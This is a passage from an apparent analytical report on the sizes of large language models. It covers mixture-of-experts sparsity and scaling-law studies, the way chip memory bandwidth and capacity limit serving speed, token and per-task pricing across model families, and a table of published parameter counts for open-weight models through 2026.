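| Active parameters | 49 billion | 1 trillion | 405 billion |
| Computation per token (FLOP) | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 8.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory at 16 bits per parameter | 2,000 GB | 2,000 GB | 810 GB |
| Memory at 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 500 GB | 203 GB |

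Mistral Large 4 needs as much memory as the dense trillion-parameter model but a twentieth of the computation. It needs two and a half times as much memory as Llama 3 405B but an eighth of the computation.

Mistral also released a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) allows 179 GB of memory per B200, so four chips hold 716 GB, enough for at most 5.7 bits for each of the model's parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 405B would fit on two B200s.

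The saving in training is just as large. Mistral trained the model in about two months on 4,000 chips. Training a dense trillion-parameter model on the same text would take 20 times as much arithmetic and more than three years on the same chips at the same efficiency.

Whether models have grown or shrunk therefore depends on whether one compares total or active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 48% more total parameters and 20% more active ones than Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, which had 675 billion total and 41 billion active. Going by the leaked figures for GPT-4, Large 4 has more than half as many total parameters as that model but less than a quarter as many active ones.

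### How much training compute sparsity saves

Training a sparse model on D tokens takes about 6 × active parameters × D operations, so inactive parameters add almost no computation. The question is how much they improve the model.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at Apple with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive, on compute budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, provided their total size could grow. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

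Their loss curves imply that a model with a sparsity ratio of about 8 needs roughly a third of the training compute of an equally good dense model, and one with a ratio of 30 needs about a sixth. These figures are approximate readings from graphs. Both savings are close to the square root of the sparsity ratio, so quadrupling the ratio roughly halves the compute needed for the same loss. If the amount of training text stays the same, the sparser model has half as many active parameters and twice as many in total, so each halving of compute roughly doubles the memory needed.

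The best number of training tokens per active parameter rises by about the same factors, three and six, from the 40 that Meta's law gave for Llama 3 405B to about 120 at a ratio of 8 and 240 at a ratio of 30. If both sets of factors are right, a sparse model matches a given dense model on the same amount of text, with a third or a sixth as many active parameters. It needs more text only if the developer spends the saved compute on a better model.

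In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests using about a seventh of the compute, but it takes up nearly three times as much memory.

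That sparse model has the same sparsity ratio as Mistral Large 4, about 20. If the factor of seven also held at Mistral's scale, Mistral Large 4 would be about as good as a dense model with 350 billion parameters trained on the same text. The extrapolation is almost 60-fold, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows why neither the 49 billion parameters the model uses nor the 1 trillion it stores is a good guide to its quality.

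Other experiments confirm that sparse models should have fewer active parameters and more tokens, but not by how much. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters, each using one expert per token. It gives these optima:

| Training compute | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
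|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| | 8 | 0.99 billion | 17 billion | 17 |
| | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| | 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 8 |
| | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

With 32 experts, the best number of tokens per active parameter is 6.5 times the dense figure at the smaller budget but 2.4 times at the larger one. Under the law in *Towards Greater Leverage*, the factor instead rises over the same range, from 2.4 to 3.2 for a model using 5 of 65 experts. The dense figures in the table are far below the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the absolute values.

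The studies also differ on whether the saving grows with the compute budget. Tian et al. and Ludziejewski et al. found that it did, while Abnar et al. saw no clear change across their budgets. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses the conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. Under those conditions, sparsity would reduce the compute needed by a similar factor at every scale.

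### Where the gain levels off

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the benefit of adding experts dropped sharply beyond 256. Another 2022 study found that experts helped less as models grew, but it had trained all its models on the same amount of text. When later researchers varied the amount of text and used smaller experts, sparse models kept their lead over dense ones.

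More recent experiments have found diminishing returns from greater sparsity but no peak when only arithmetic is counted. Tian and colleagues varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the computation per token fixed, and the sparsest model always had the lowest loss. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted a formula to about 150 training runs and found that loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity ratio in their data, about 67.

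The formulas disagree about what happens beyond that. Abnar and colleagues extended DeepMind's formula to:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

N is the total parameter count and S is the share of experts that are inactive. The fitted values of δ and γ are almost equal, and (1 − S) × N is roughly the active parameter count, so the last term mostly reflects active parameters. The λ term gives the separate effect of sparsity. In the Apple fit λ is negative, and this term falls from 0.46 in a dense model to 0.26 when 29 of every 30 experts are inactive. Sarkar and colleagues use the same term, with S as the share of inactive parameters, but their λ is positive, so sparsity carries a penalty that must eventually outweigh its benefits. They note that their data determine several of the constants only in combination, so the sign of λ is weak evidence either way.

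A limit on total parameters changes the answer much more. With a fixed total, making a model sparser leaves fewer active parameters, and beyond some point this does more harm than the extra training text does good. Even then, sparse models can win. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and sparse ones with the same total size and training compute. The versions with two and four experts had a lower loss and needed 36% and 61% less computation per token. The best number of experts in their law depends on the memory available, including space for 16,000 tokens of context:

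| Training compute | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

For a given amount of memory, a developer with more training compute should build a denser model. Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern. High sparsity suits developers who have plenty of memory relative to their compute.

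### Memory and reasoning

If total parameters determine what a model can store and active parameters determine how much it computes, adding experts might help recall more than reasoning. Li's finding that total size predicts the recall of obscure facts is consistent with a benefit to recall. The evidence that adding experts helps reasoning less is weaker.

Abnar and colleagues compared models of differing sparsity that had reached the same pretraining loss. Sparsity made no difference on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read, denser models did better. The researchers suspect this is because denser models do more computation per token, but they didn't establish the cause. They also cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues, in which adding experts kept improving memorisation, while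 reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total size. That comparison favours dense models, which do far more computation per token than sparse models of equal total size.

A sparse model may be able to make up for some of its lower computation per token by reasoning at greater length. The Apple team varied the length of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, using dense Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one sparse model. All the models improved with longer solutions, and the sparse model gained more accuracy per additional word than the trend among dense models predicted for its number of active parameters. This evidence comes from only one sparse model on one test.

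Training after pretraining also matters a great deal. Stanciuc reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28% to 41%. Differences between finished models are therefore weak evidence of how sparsity affects reasoning.

### Costs in hardware and data

Counting only arithmetic makes sparse models look more efficient than they are, partly because it ignores how much memory the chips have to read. A single token needs few experts, but a service processes tokens from many users together. In the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, plus a shared one. If tokens are spread evenly across the experts, 100 tokens will need about 96% of them. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model, even though each expert processes only about three tokens. Sparse models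 are therefore cheap to run mainly when a service has enough users to keep every expert busy.

Large models also spread their experts over many chips. In every layer, each token's numbers have to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Links between servers are much slower than links inside a server, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

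Sarkar and colleagues estimated the effect of these delays by combining their scaling law with a model of training speed. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they considered took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. When they fixed the number of chips and days instead of the amount of arithmetic, the best sparsity ratio was between about 12 and 27, with no steady trend as the budget grew. In one simulation of 20 days on 256 chips, the model with the lowest predicted loss did 36% less useful arithmetic than the one that kept the chips busiest.

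Their own measurements suggest that these estimates overstate how inefficiently sparse models use chips. They trained two models with 8.5 billion active parameters each, one with 66 billion parameters in total and the other with 250 billion, so the ratios of total to active parameters were about 8 and 29. The speed model predicted that the sparser one would use the chips 36% less efficiently, but the measured difference was 8%. If that holds more widely, the best ratio for training is higher than the calculation suggests.

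A router can also keep choosing the same few experts. The chips holding them then become a bottleneck, and the neglected experts get too little training to be useful. To reduce the imbalance, developers may add a penalty for it to the training loss. Another method is to add a small bonus to the scores of underused experts and update it after each training step. The bonus affects which experts the layer selects but not how much weight their outputs get. Tian and colleagues found that poor balance made models worse, and that fewer, larger experts then worked best. With good balance, they got the best results from many small experts plus a single shared one.

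Scarce data weaken the case for sparsity in a different way. Suppose a developer has 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, and wants to train on each of them once. With 40, 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter, the compute-optimal models are:

| Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 900 billion | 900 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
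| 8 | 300 billion | 2.4 trillion | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 | 150 billion | 4.5 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

By the approximate factors above, all three models would reach the same loss. For a developer with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP available, the sparsest model is clearly the best. A developer with six times as much can already train the dense one, and could use the compute saved by sparsity only by repeating text or making the model larger than the compute-optimal size. The sizes are rough because the calculation extrapolates by a factor of more than 30,000 from runs of at most 10²¹ FLOP.

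### How sparse the closed models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models. Large open-weight models commonly have sparsity ratios of 20 to 30. Outside analysts disagree about whether the largest closed models have similar ratios or ones closer to 8, the ratio in the GPT-4 leaks.

The argument for a lower ratio of total to active parameters is that the memory of the systems that serve a model limits its total size, and within that limit, more active parameters make a better model. The leading American companies have the compute to train and run such models. On this view, Chinese developers chose high sparsity because they were short of compute. Limited training text also favors a lower ratio. Abnar and colleagues and Ludziejewski and colleagues both found that, for fixed memory, the best model becomes denser as training compute grows, which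 supports this argument.

Those who expect higher ratios point out that open-weight models have become sparser over time and that sparsity helps large models more than small ones. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, has a ratio of about 23, although it is small enough that memory can't have forced the choice. They also question whether the leading companies are short of data, since outsiders don't know how much those companies have collected. Sarkar and colleagues measured a small loss of speed at a ratio of 29, which also supports this view, although their measurement covers only training.

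Both arguments are sound under their own assumptions. If total size is the limit, a developer should use more of the parameters for each token, and if compute is the limit, it should store more. It is plausible that the largest closed models are denser, but the only direct evidence is a leak about a model from 2023. The disagreement also makes estimates of closed models' sizes much less certain, because price is a better guide to active parameters than to total ones. A model whose price suggests 100 billion active parameters would have 800 billion in total if the ratio of total to active parameters were 8, and 3 trillion if it were 30.

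## How chips, prices and demand set the size that pays

The chips that run a language model often spend more time fetching its parameters from memory than multiplying them. Memory speed and capacity therefore largely determine how large a model a company can serve at an acceptable speed and price. The hardware that arrived in 2025 had much faster memory and much more of it.

### Reading the parameters for every token

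A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory. This takes at least the size of those parameters in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.

Llama 3 405B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 203 GB and fits on two of Nvidia's B200 chips. Together the chips read about 16 terabytes a second, so one pass through the model takes 12.7 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 79 tokens a second. At the chips' top speed, the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.04 milliseconds.

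A service can use the idle time by batching, which means processing tokens for many users together. Once a chip has read a parameter, it can apply it to every user's token. But each conversation also has its own KV cache, the stored results for its earlier tokens, and no other conversation can share the cost of reading it. For a batch of B conversations:

time per pass ≥ (W + B × K) / M

W is the size of the parameters read, K is the average cache size, and M is the memory speed. Each pass produces B tokens, so the memory time per token is W/(B × M) + K/M. A larger batch reduces only the first term.

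Qwen3-32B, for example, takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, plus 8 GB for a cache of 32,000 tokens. The table's figures are based on running the model on one Nvidia H200 chip, which has 141 GB of memory, reads 4.8 terabytes a second and costs $3 an hour. They include only the time spent reading memory.

| Conversations at once | Tokens in each | Memory read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
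|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 72 GB | 67 | $12.50 |
| 9 | 32,000 | 136 GB | 35 | $2.60 |
| 90 | 3,200 | 136 GB | 35 | $0.26 |

Batching nine long conversations cuts the cost by almost 80% but halves the speed for each user. Ten times as many short conversations fit in the same memory, so each token costs a tenth as much.

In a sparse model, W also grows with the number of users, because a larger batch needs more of the experts.

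Input tokens cost less to process than output tokens. All the tokens of a prompt are known in advance, so the chips can process them together, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. In Anthropic's October 2026 price list, *Pricing*, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model.

### Why more machines make a model slower

Chips in the same server or rack have very fast links, so they can each hold a slice of every layer and read their slices at the same time. Links between servers or racks are much slower, so a model too big for one system is usually split by layers, with the early layers on one system and the later ones on the next. Each token passes through the systems in turn. While one system processes a token, the others can work on other users' tokens, but each user has to wait for the whole chain.

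A model with 7.2 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each would fill nearly half the memory of five servers with eight B200 chips each. If caches fill the rest, a token takes about 68 milliseconds to pass through all five servers. A GB200 rack links 72 chips with the same kind of memory, and they can read all of it in 24 milliseconds. If the model produces three tokens per pass, by drafting several and keeping those that pass a check, it writes at most 44 tokens a second on the five servers and 125 on the rack. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would then take over seven and a half minutes on the servers and under three on the rack.

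### A ceiling for each generation of chips

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on the size of model that each generation of hardware can serve. An outside estimate from 2026 uses these assumptions:

- Users want up to 80 tokens a second.
- Drafting triples the speed, so each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds.
- Parameters take up half the memory, at 4 bits each, and caches take up the other half.
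- All the experts of a layer sit in the same server or rack.
- Reading memory is the only delay.

Let T be the time a system needs to read its whole memory, and S the number of systems in the chain. A token waits T/2 at each system for the parameters. Each system also reads caches, but only for the conversations it is working on at that moment, which are one in S of the total. Over the whole chain, the cache reading adds up to another T/2. The condition is therefore:

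(S + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

For GB200 racks, T is 24 milliseconds. Two racks take 3 × 12 = 36 milliseconds, just within the limit, and a third rack would bring the total to 48. Two racks have about 27.6 terabytes of memory, half of which holds 27.6 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

| System | Year widely available | Time to read all memory | Systems in the chain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
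| H100 server | 2023 | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

The years are based on the assumption that each system becomes widely available about a year after its release. The last two rows use expected specifications and delivery dates. The next generation, Feynman, would raise the limit above a quadrillion parameters.

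By this account, hardware limited model sizes most in 2024. A leading training run that year used an estimated 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a sparsity ratio of 8 and 120 training tokens per active parameter, the compute-optimal model would have had 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total, more than three times what two H100 servers could hold. The compute-optimal model for 2023, with about 1.4 trillion total parameters, almost fitted. The one for 2025 would have had 7.2 trillion and fitted easily on GB200 racks.

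The ceilings in the table depend most on the speed assumptions. Without drafting, even one H100 server would take 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens a second, and the ceilings would apply at 27 tokens a second instead of 80. Small changes to the target speed also have large effects, because only whole systems can be added or removed. At 75 tokens a second, three H100 servers would be fast enough and could hold 1.9 trillion parameters. At 66, two H200 servers could hold more than 2 trillion. Storing parameters at 8 bits would halve every ceiling.

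The assumption about experts is not a strict limit either, since DeepSeek spreads the experts of its V3 model over several servers. Network and arithmetic delays, by contrast, lower the real ceilings. But all these effects are much smaller than the 24-fold difference between H200 servers and GB200 racks, so the claim that the new racks removed a tight limit is much safer than any single number in the table.

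The ceiling can explain why companies did not offer a fast 4-trillion-parameter model in 2024, but not why the leading models seem to have been so small. Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are far below 1.1 trillion parameters, so cost and demand must have mattered too.

### Pressures toward smaller models

Erdil's first reason is the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which providers struggled to meet. A company can't quickly buy more chips, but it can serve more people with the same chips if each token takes less computation.

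OpenAI's models became cheaper and faster over the following year and a half. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second. By November 2024, GPT-4o cost $10 and ran at 100 to 150 tokens a second.

Capacity still seems to be scarce for the largest models. Anthropic excludes Fable, its most capable generally available line, from its free plan. Subscribers to the two most expensive plans can use at most half their weekly allowance on it, and they get priority when traffic is high. These limits may also help sell more expensive plans, so they are only indirect evidence of a shortage.

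Reasoning made speed more valuable. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about six tokens a second, so a chatbot that wrote at that speed used to be fast enough. If a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for each one it shows, it needs more than 60 tokens a second to keep up with the same reader.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) describes how an agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again, and how the model processes a longer record each time. If 50 steps add 2,000 tokens each, the record reaches 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed 2.55 million input tokens in total. At $8 per million, the input price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, this would cost about $20.

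Providers avoid most of that cost by keeping the KV cache between steps. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input already in the cache, so the 50 steps cost about $1.30, plus a small surcharge for storing new text. But the cache has to stay in memory, and the chips still have to read it for every token they generate.

A slow model also delays everything that depends on its answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can pay double for up to 2.5 times the speed. The price list also includes a half-price option for customers who can wait while Anthropic processes their requests in bulk. Batching probably explains much of the price difference, since small batches run faster but fewer users share the cost.

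Finally, some people want to run models on their own machines, for privacy or to work offline. Memory is the main obstacle. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB, which a good laptop has. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, called one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, "truly astonishing".

Much larger models can run at home, but on expensive equipment. Willison (2025) reports that the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1 trillion parameters, on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. The model took up 658 GB and generated about 15 tokens a second. Reading all 658 GB for each token would have required almost 10 terabytes a second, more than a B200 can read. The Macs could reach this speed because Kimi is a sparse model and had only one user, so they had to read only the active parameters for each token.

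### Pressures toward larger models

Some customers will pay much more for a model that can do harder work. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 for the most difficult technical projects, which can run for days, and recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Spending several hundred dollars on tokens can be a bargain if the alternative is a week of a specialist's time.

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 95%. A difference that chatbot users would barely notice can therefore determine whether an agent is worth using. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

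Newer chips also make large models cheaper to run. Rubin chips should read memory 2.75 times as fast as GB200 chips and do 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. By one rough estimate, each processor will cost 90% more to run, including its share of the data centre. Each gigabyte read would then cost about 30% less, and each operation about 45% less. Erdil expected such hardware progress to push the best model size back up, because larger models gain more from a bigger budget for each answer.

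A large model can also justify its cost by helping to train smaller ones. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. Meta has reportedly done the same with its cheapest model, Muse Ember. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), a software directory entry, cites Meta as saying that Ember was the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full, Meta's most capable model.

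Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could have served a model with around 100 trillion parameters, 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. The price would have been $3,000 per million output tokens, which is 75 times the current price of Fable 5.2. At that price the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person, and Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

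### Prices per token and per task

Prices within a single model family now vary widely, as Anthropic's do. The Fable price comes from Anthropic's page for the model, and the Opus and Sonnet prices come from its October price list. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) gives the price of Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, which Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes as built for high-volume work where cost matters.

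| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Fable costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku. Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, so Fable then costs only 16 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember also cost more with long prompts. These increases would make sense if caches account for much of the cost of serving small models, since a small model's cache is large relative to its parameters.

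A lower price per token doesn't always lower the bill by the same percentage. Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5, but Willison found that it splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the same text costs about 87.5% less. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here*, puts the overall saving at nearly 75%. If that figure refers to whole tasks, the new model must also read or write more text to complete them.

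The testing company Artificial Analysis directly measures the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including programming, office work and physics. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026) reported that Ember came within eight points of Meta's much more expensive Muse Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

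| Model (reasoning effort) | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 | 3.5 |

Token prices explain only part of the fiftyfold difference. Average prices vary by at most a factor of 10.7 across Meta's models, so the remaining factor of almost five must come mainly from Wonder using more tokens per task.

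The cost gap has since widened. On December 8, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Ember 1.1 cost $0.08 per task, a ninetieth of Wonder's cost. Ember 1.1 uses 96,000 output tokens per task, up from its predecessor's 84,000, but Meta cut token prices by 30% and the price of cached input by half.

Ember does worst on factual knowledge. On one test, its first version answered 21.1% of questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku 5.5, which has the same overall score. Much of the gap is because Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions, but version 1.1 attempted more and still got only 25.0% right. This fits the evidence that small models can't store as many facts as large ones, although Meta hasn't published Ember's size.

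Two models with the same token prices can also differ greatly in cost per task. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as Haiku 5.5. But a task costs $0.41 with Haiku, about three times as much as with Ember. Ember writes roughly a third as many tokens, and its cached input, which makes up most of the cost of agent tasks, is 60% cheaper.

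Sometimes a model with expensive tokens costs only a little more to use. Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Claude Opus 5, but *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts its cost per task at $2.75, compared with $2.03 for Opus. Fable therefore used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by price. Opus was still the better buy on this test, since it scored 61 and Fable scored 60. (Those scores come from an earlier version of the index and aren't comparable with the ones in the table.)

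All these figures are averages over attempts, including failed ones. A customer wants a finished task, and the expected cost of one is:

cost per finished task = (c + v) / p

Here c is the cost of an attempt, v is the cost of checking its result, and p is the chance that it succeeds. The formula assumes that the customer can recognise a failure and try again, with the same chance of success each time. Suppose one attempt costs $0.14 with a small model and $6.95 with a large one, as with Ember and Wonder.

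| Cost of checking one result | How much more often the large model must succeed to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic test) | 50 times as often |
| $5 | 2.3 times as often |
| $50 | 1.14 times as often |

The small model is almost always cheaper when a computer can check the results, provided it can do the task. If an expert has to spend half an hour checking each result, the price of tokens hardly matters, and a small advantage in reliability justifies the large model. Ember and Wonder both scored 68.1% on a test of automated business workflows, so paying for Wonder there would bring no benefit, however much checking costs.

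### Price is not size

A model's price is not a reliable guide to its size, because the same model can have several prices. In October, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10 in bulk processing, $20 normally and $40 in fast mode. Anthropic's most expensive model in the summer of 2025, Opus 4.1, costs $75 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2, its best public model, costs $40. A smaller model could explain this drop of almost half, but better chips, larger batches or a lower profit margin could explain it just as well.

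Competition also affects prices. Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Ember come from three companies and launched at the same price, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It is much more likely that the companies matched each other's prices than that they built models of the same size. Output from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 304 billion parameters, costs less, at $0.27 per million tokens according to Willison.

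## How large the models released since 2023 have been

The companies with the most capable models rarely disclose how large they are. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and had graded each estimate of training compute by reliability. Only nine estimates got the top grade, and none of them were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Reliable information on the size of closed models is also scarce, and outsiders have only a few remarks by executives, some leaks and many estimates.

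### Sizes that developers have published

The largest of the leading open-weight models grew about sevenfold between July 2024 and July 2026. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models, in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek kept that size through version 3.2 (FriendliAI, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*). *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, on April 24, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in July 2026. Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, said its models had been the largest open models in nine of the previous twelve months.

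Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model within days of Kimi K3, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Constantin (2026), in *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it*, relays a report that MiniMax was planning an open model with 2.7 trillion parameters. The table leaves out models that were only planned. Its figures for models from late 2026 come mainly from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built for a South Korean government project. The developers disclosed all the sizes in the table except that of GLM-5.4, which comes from a news report.

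| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion (dense) | Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | FriendliAI |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 285 billion | 13 billion | DeepSeek |
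| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Kimi |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | not given | 华尔街见闻 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion of lookup memory | 16 billion (8 billion for input) | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 or 52 billion | Franzen, Stanciuc |
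| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | *K2-Horizon* |
| GLM-5.4 | December 2026 | about 750 billion | not given | 凤凰网 (a Chinese news site) |

From Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3, the largest total parameter count doubled roughly every nine months. The number of active parameters fell from 405 billion to 37 billion and then 32 billion as developers turned to mixture-of-experts designs, and has since risen to 49 billion in V4-Pro and 104 billion in Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as the Llama model but uses a quarter as many for each token. It accounts for most of the recent rise in active parameters, since none of the later models with a published active count uses more than 52 billion.

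A.X K2 has more total parameters than its predecessor, with 256 experts per layer instead of 192, but still has 33 billion active parameters.

The growth in total size did not require larger training runs. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V4-Pro's 33 trillion took 9.7 × 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about four times as much as V4-Pro. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens for Kimi K3, but matching Llama's compute would have taken 61 trillion, and even V4.1-Flash had only 45 trillion. Kimi K2 and V4-Pro trained on about 480 and 670 tokens per active parameter, well above the 240 or so that studies of sparse models imply is compute-optimal for models this sparse. Their developers chose fewer active parameters than would have made the best use of the training compute,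 which makes the models cheaper to use.

Even a published size depends on what the developer counts. DeepSeek's paper gives V4-Flash 284 billion parameters, its model card gives 285 billion, and Willison gives 304 billion. The difference is larger for V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network, or 748 billion including the 196 billion in Engram, a memory from which the model looks up a few entries at a time.

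### Smaller models that match larger ones

The largest open-weight model has often not been the best one. Erdil notes that in December 2024 the two open-weight models ranked highest on Artificial Analysis' quality index were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, although the larger Llama 3.1 405B was already available. The two top-ranked models both outperformed the original GPT-4.

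In DeepSeek's own tests, some of its newer models have matched or beaten larger predecessors. The pretrained V4-Flash beat the pretrained V3.2 on most tests with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Five months later, the pretrained V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro, and 5% to 10% better on held-out tests. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash has a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and a quarter of its active ones. Including Engram would raise the share of total parameters to almost half, while the share of active parameters is 16% for reading input and 33% for writing. By the usual formula, V4.1-Flash also took less than half as much training compute as V4-Pro, despite having more training data.

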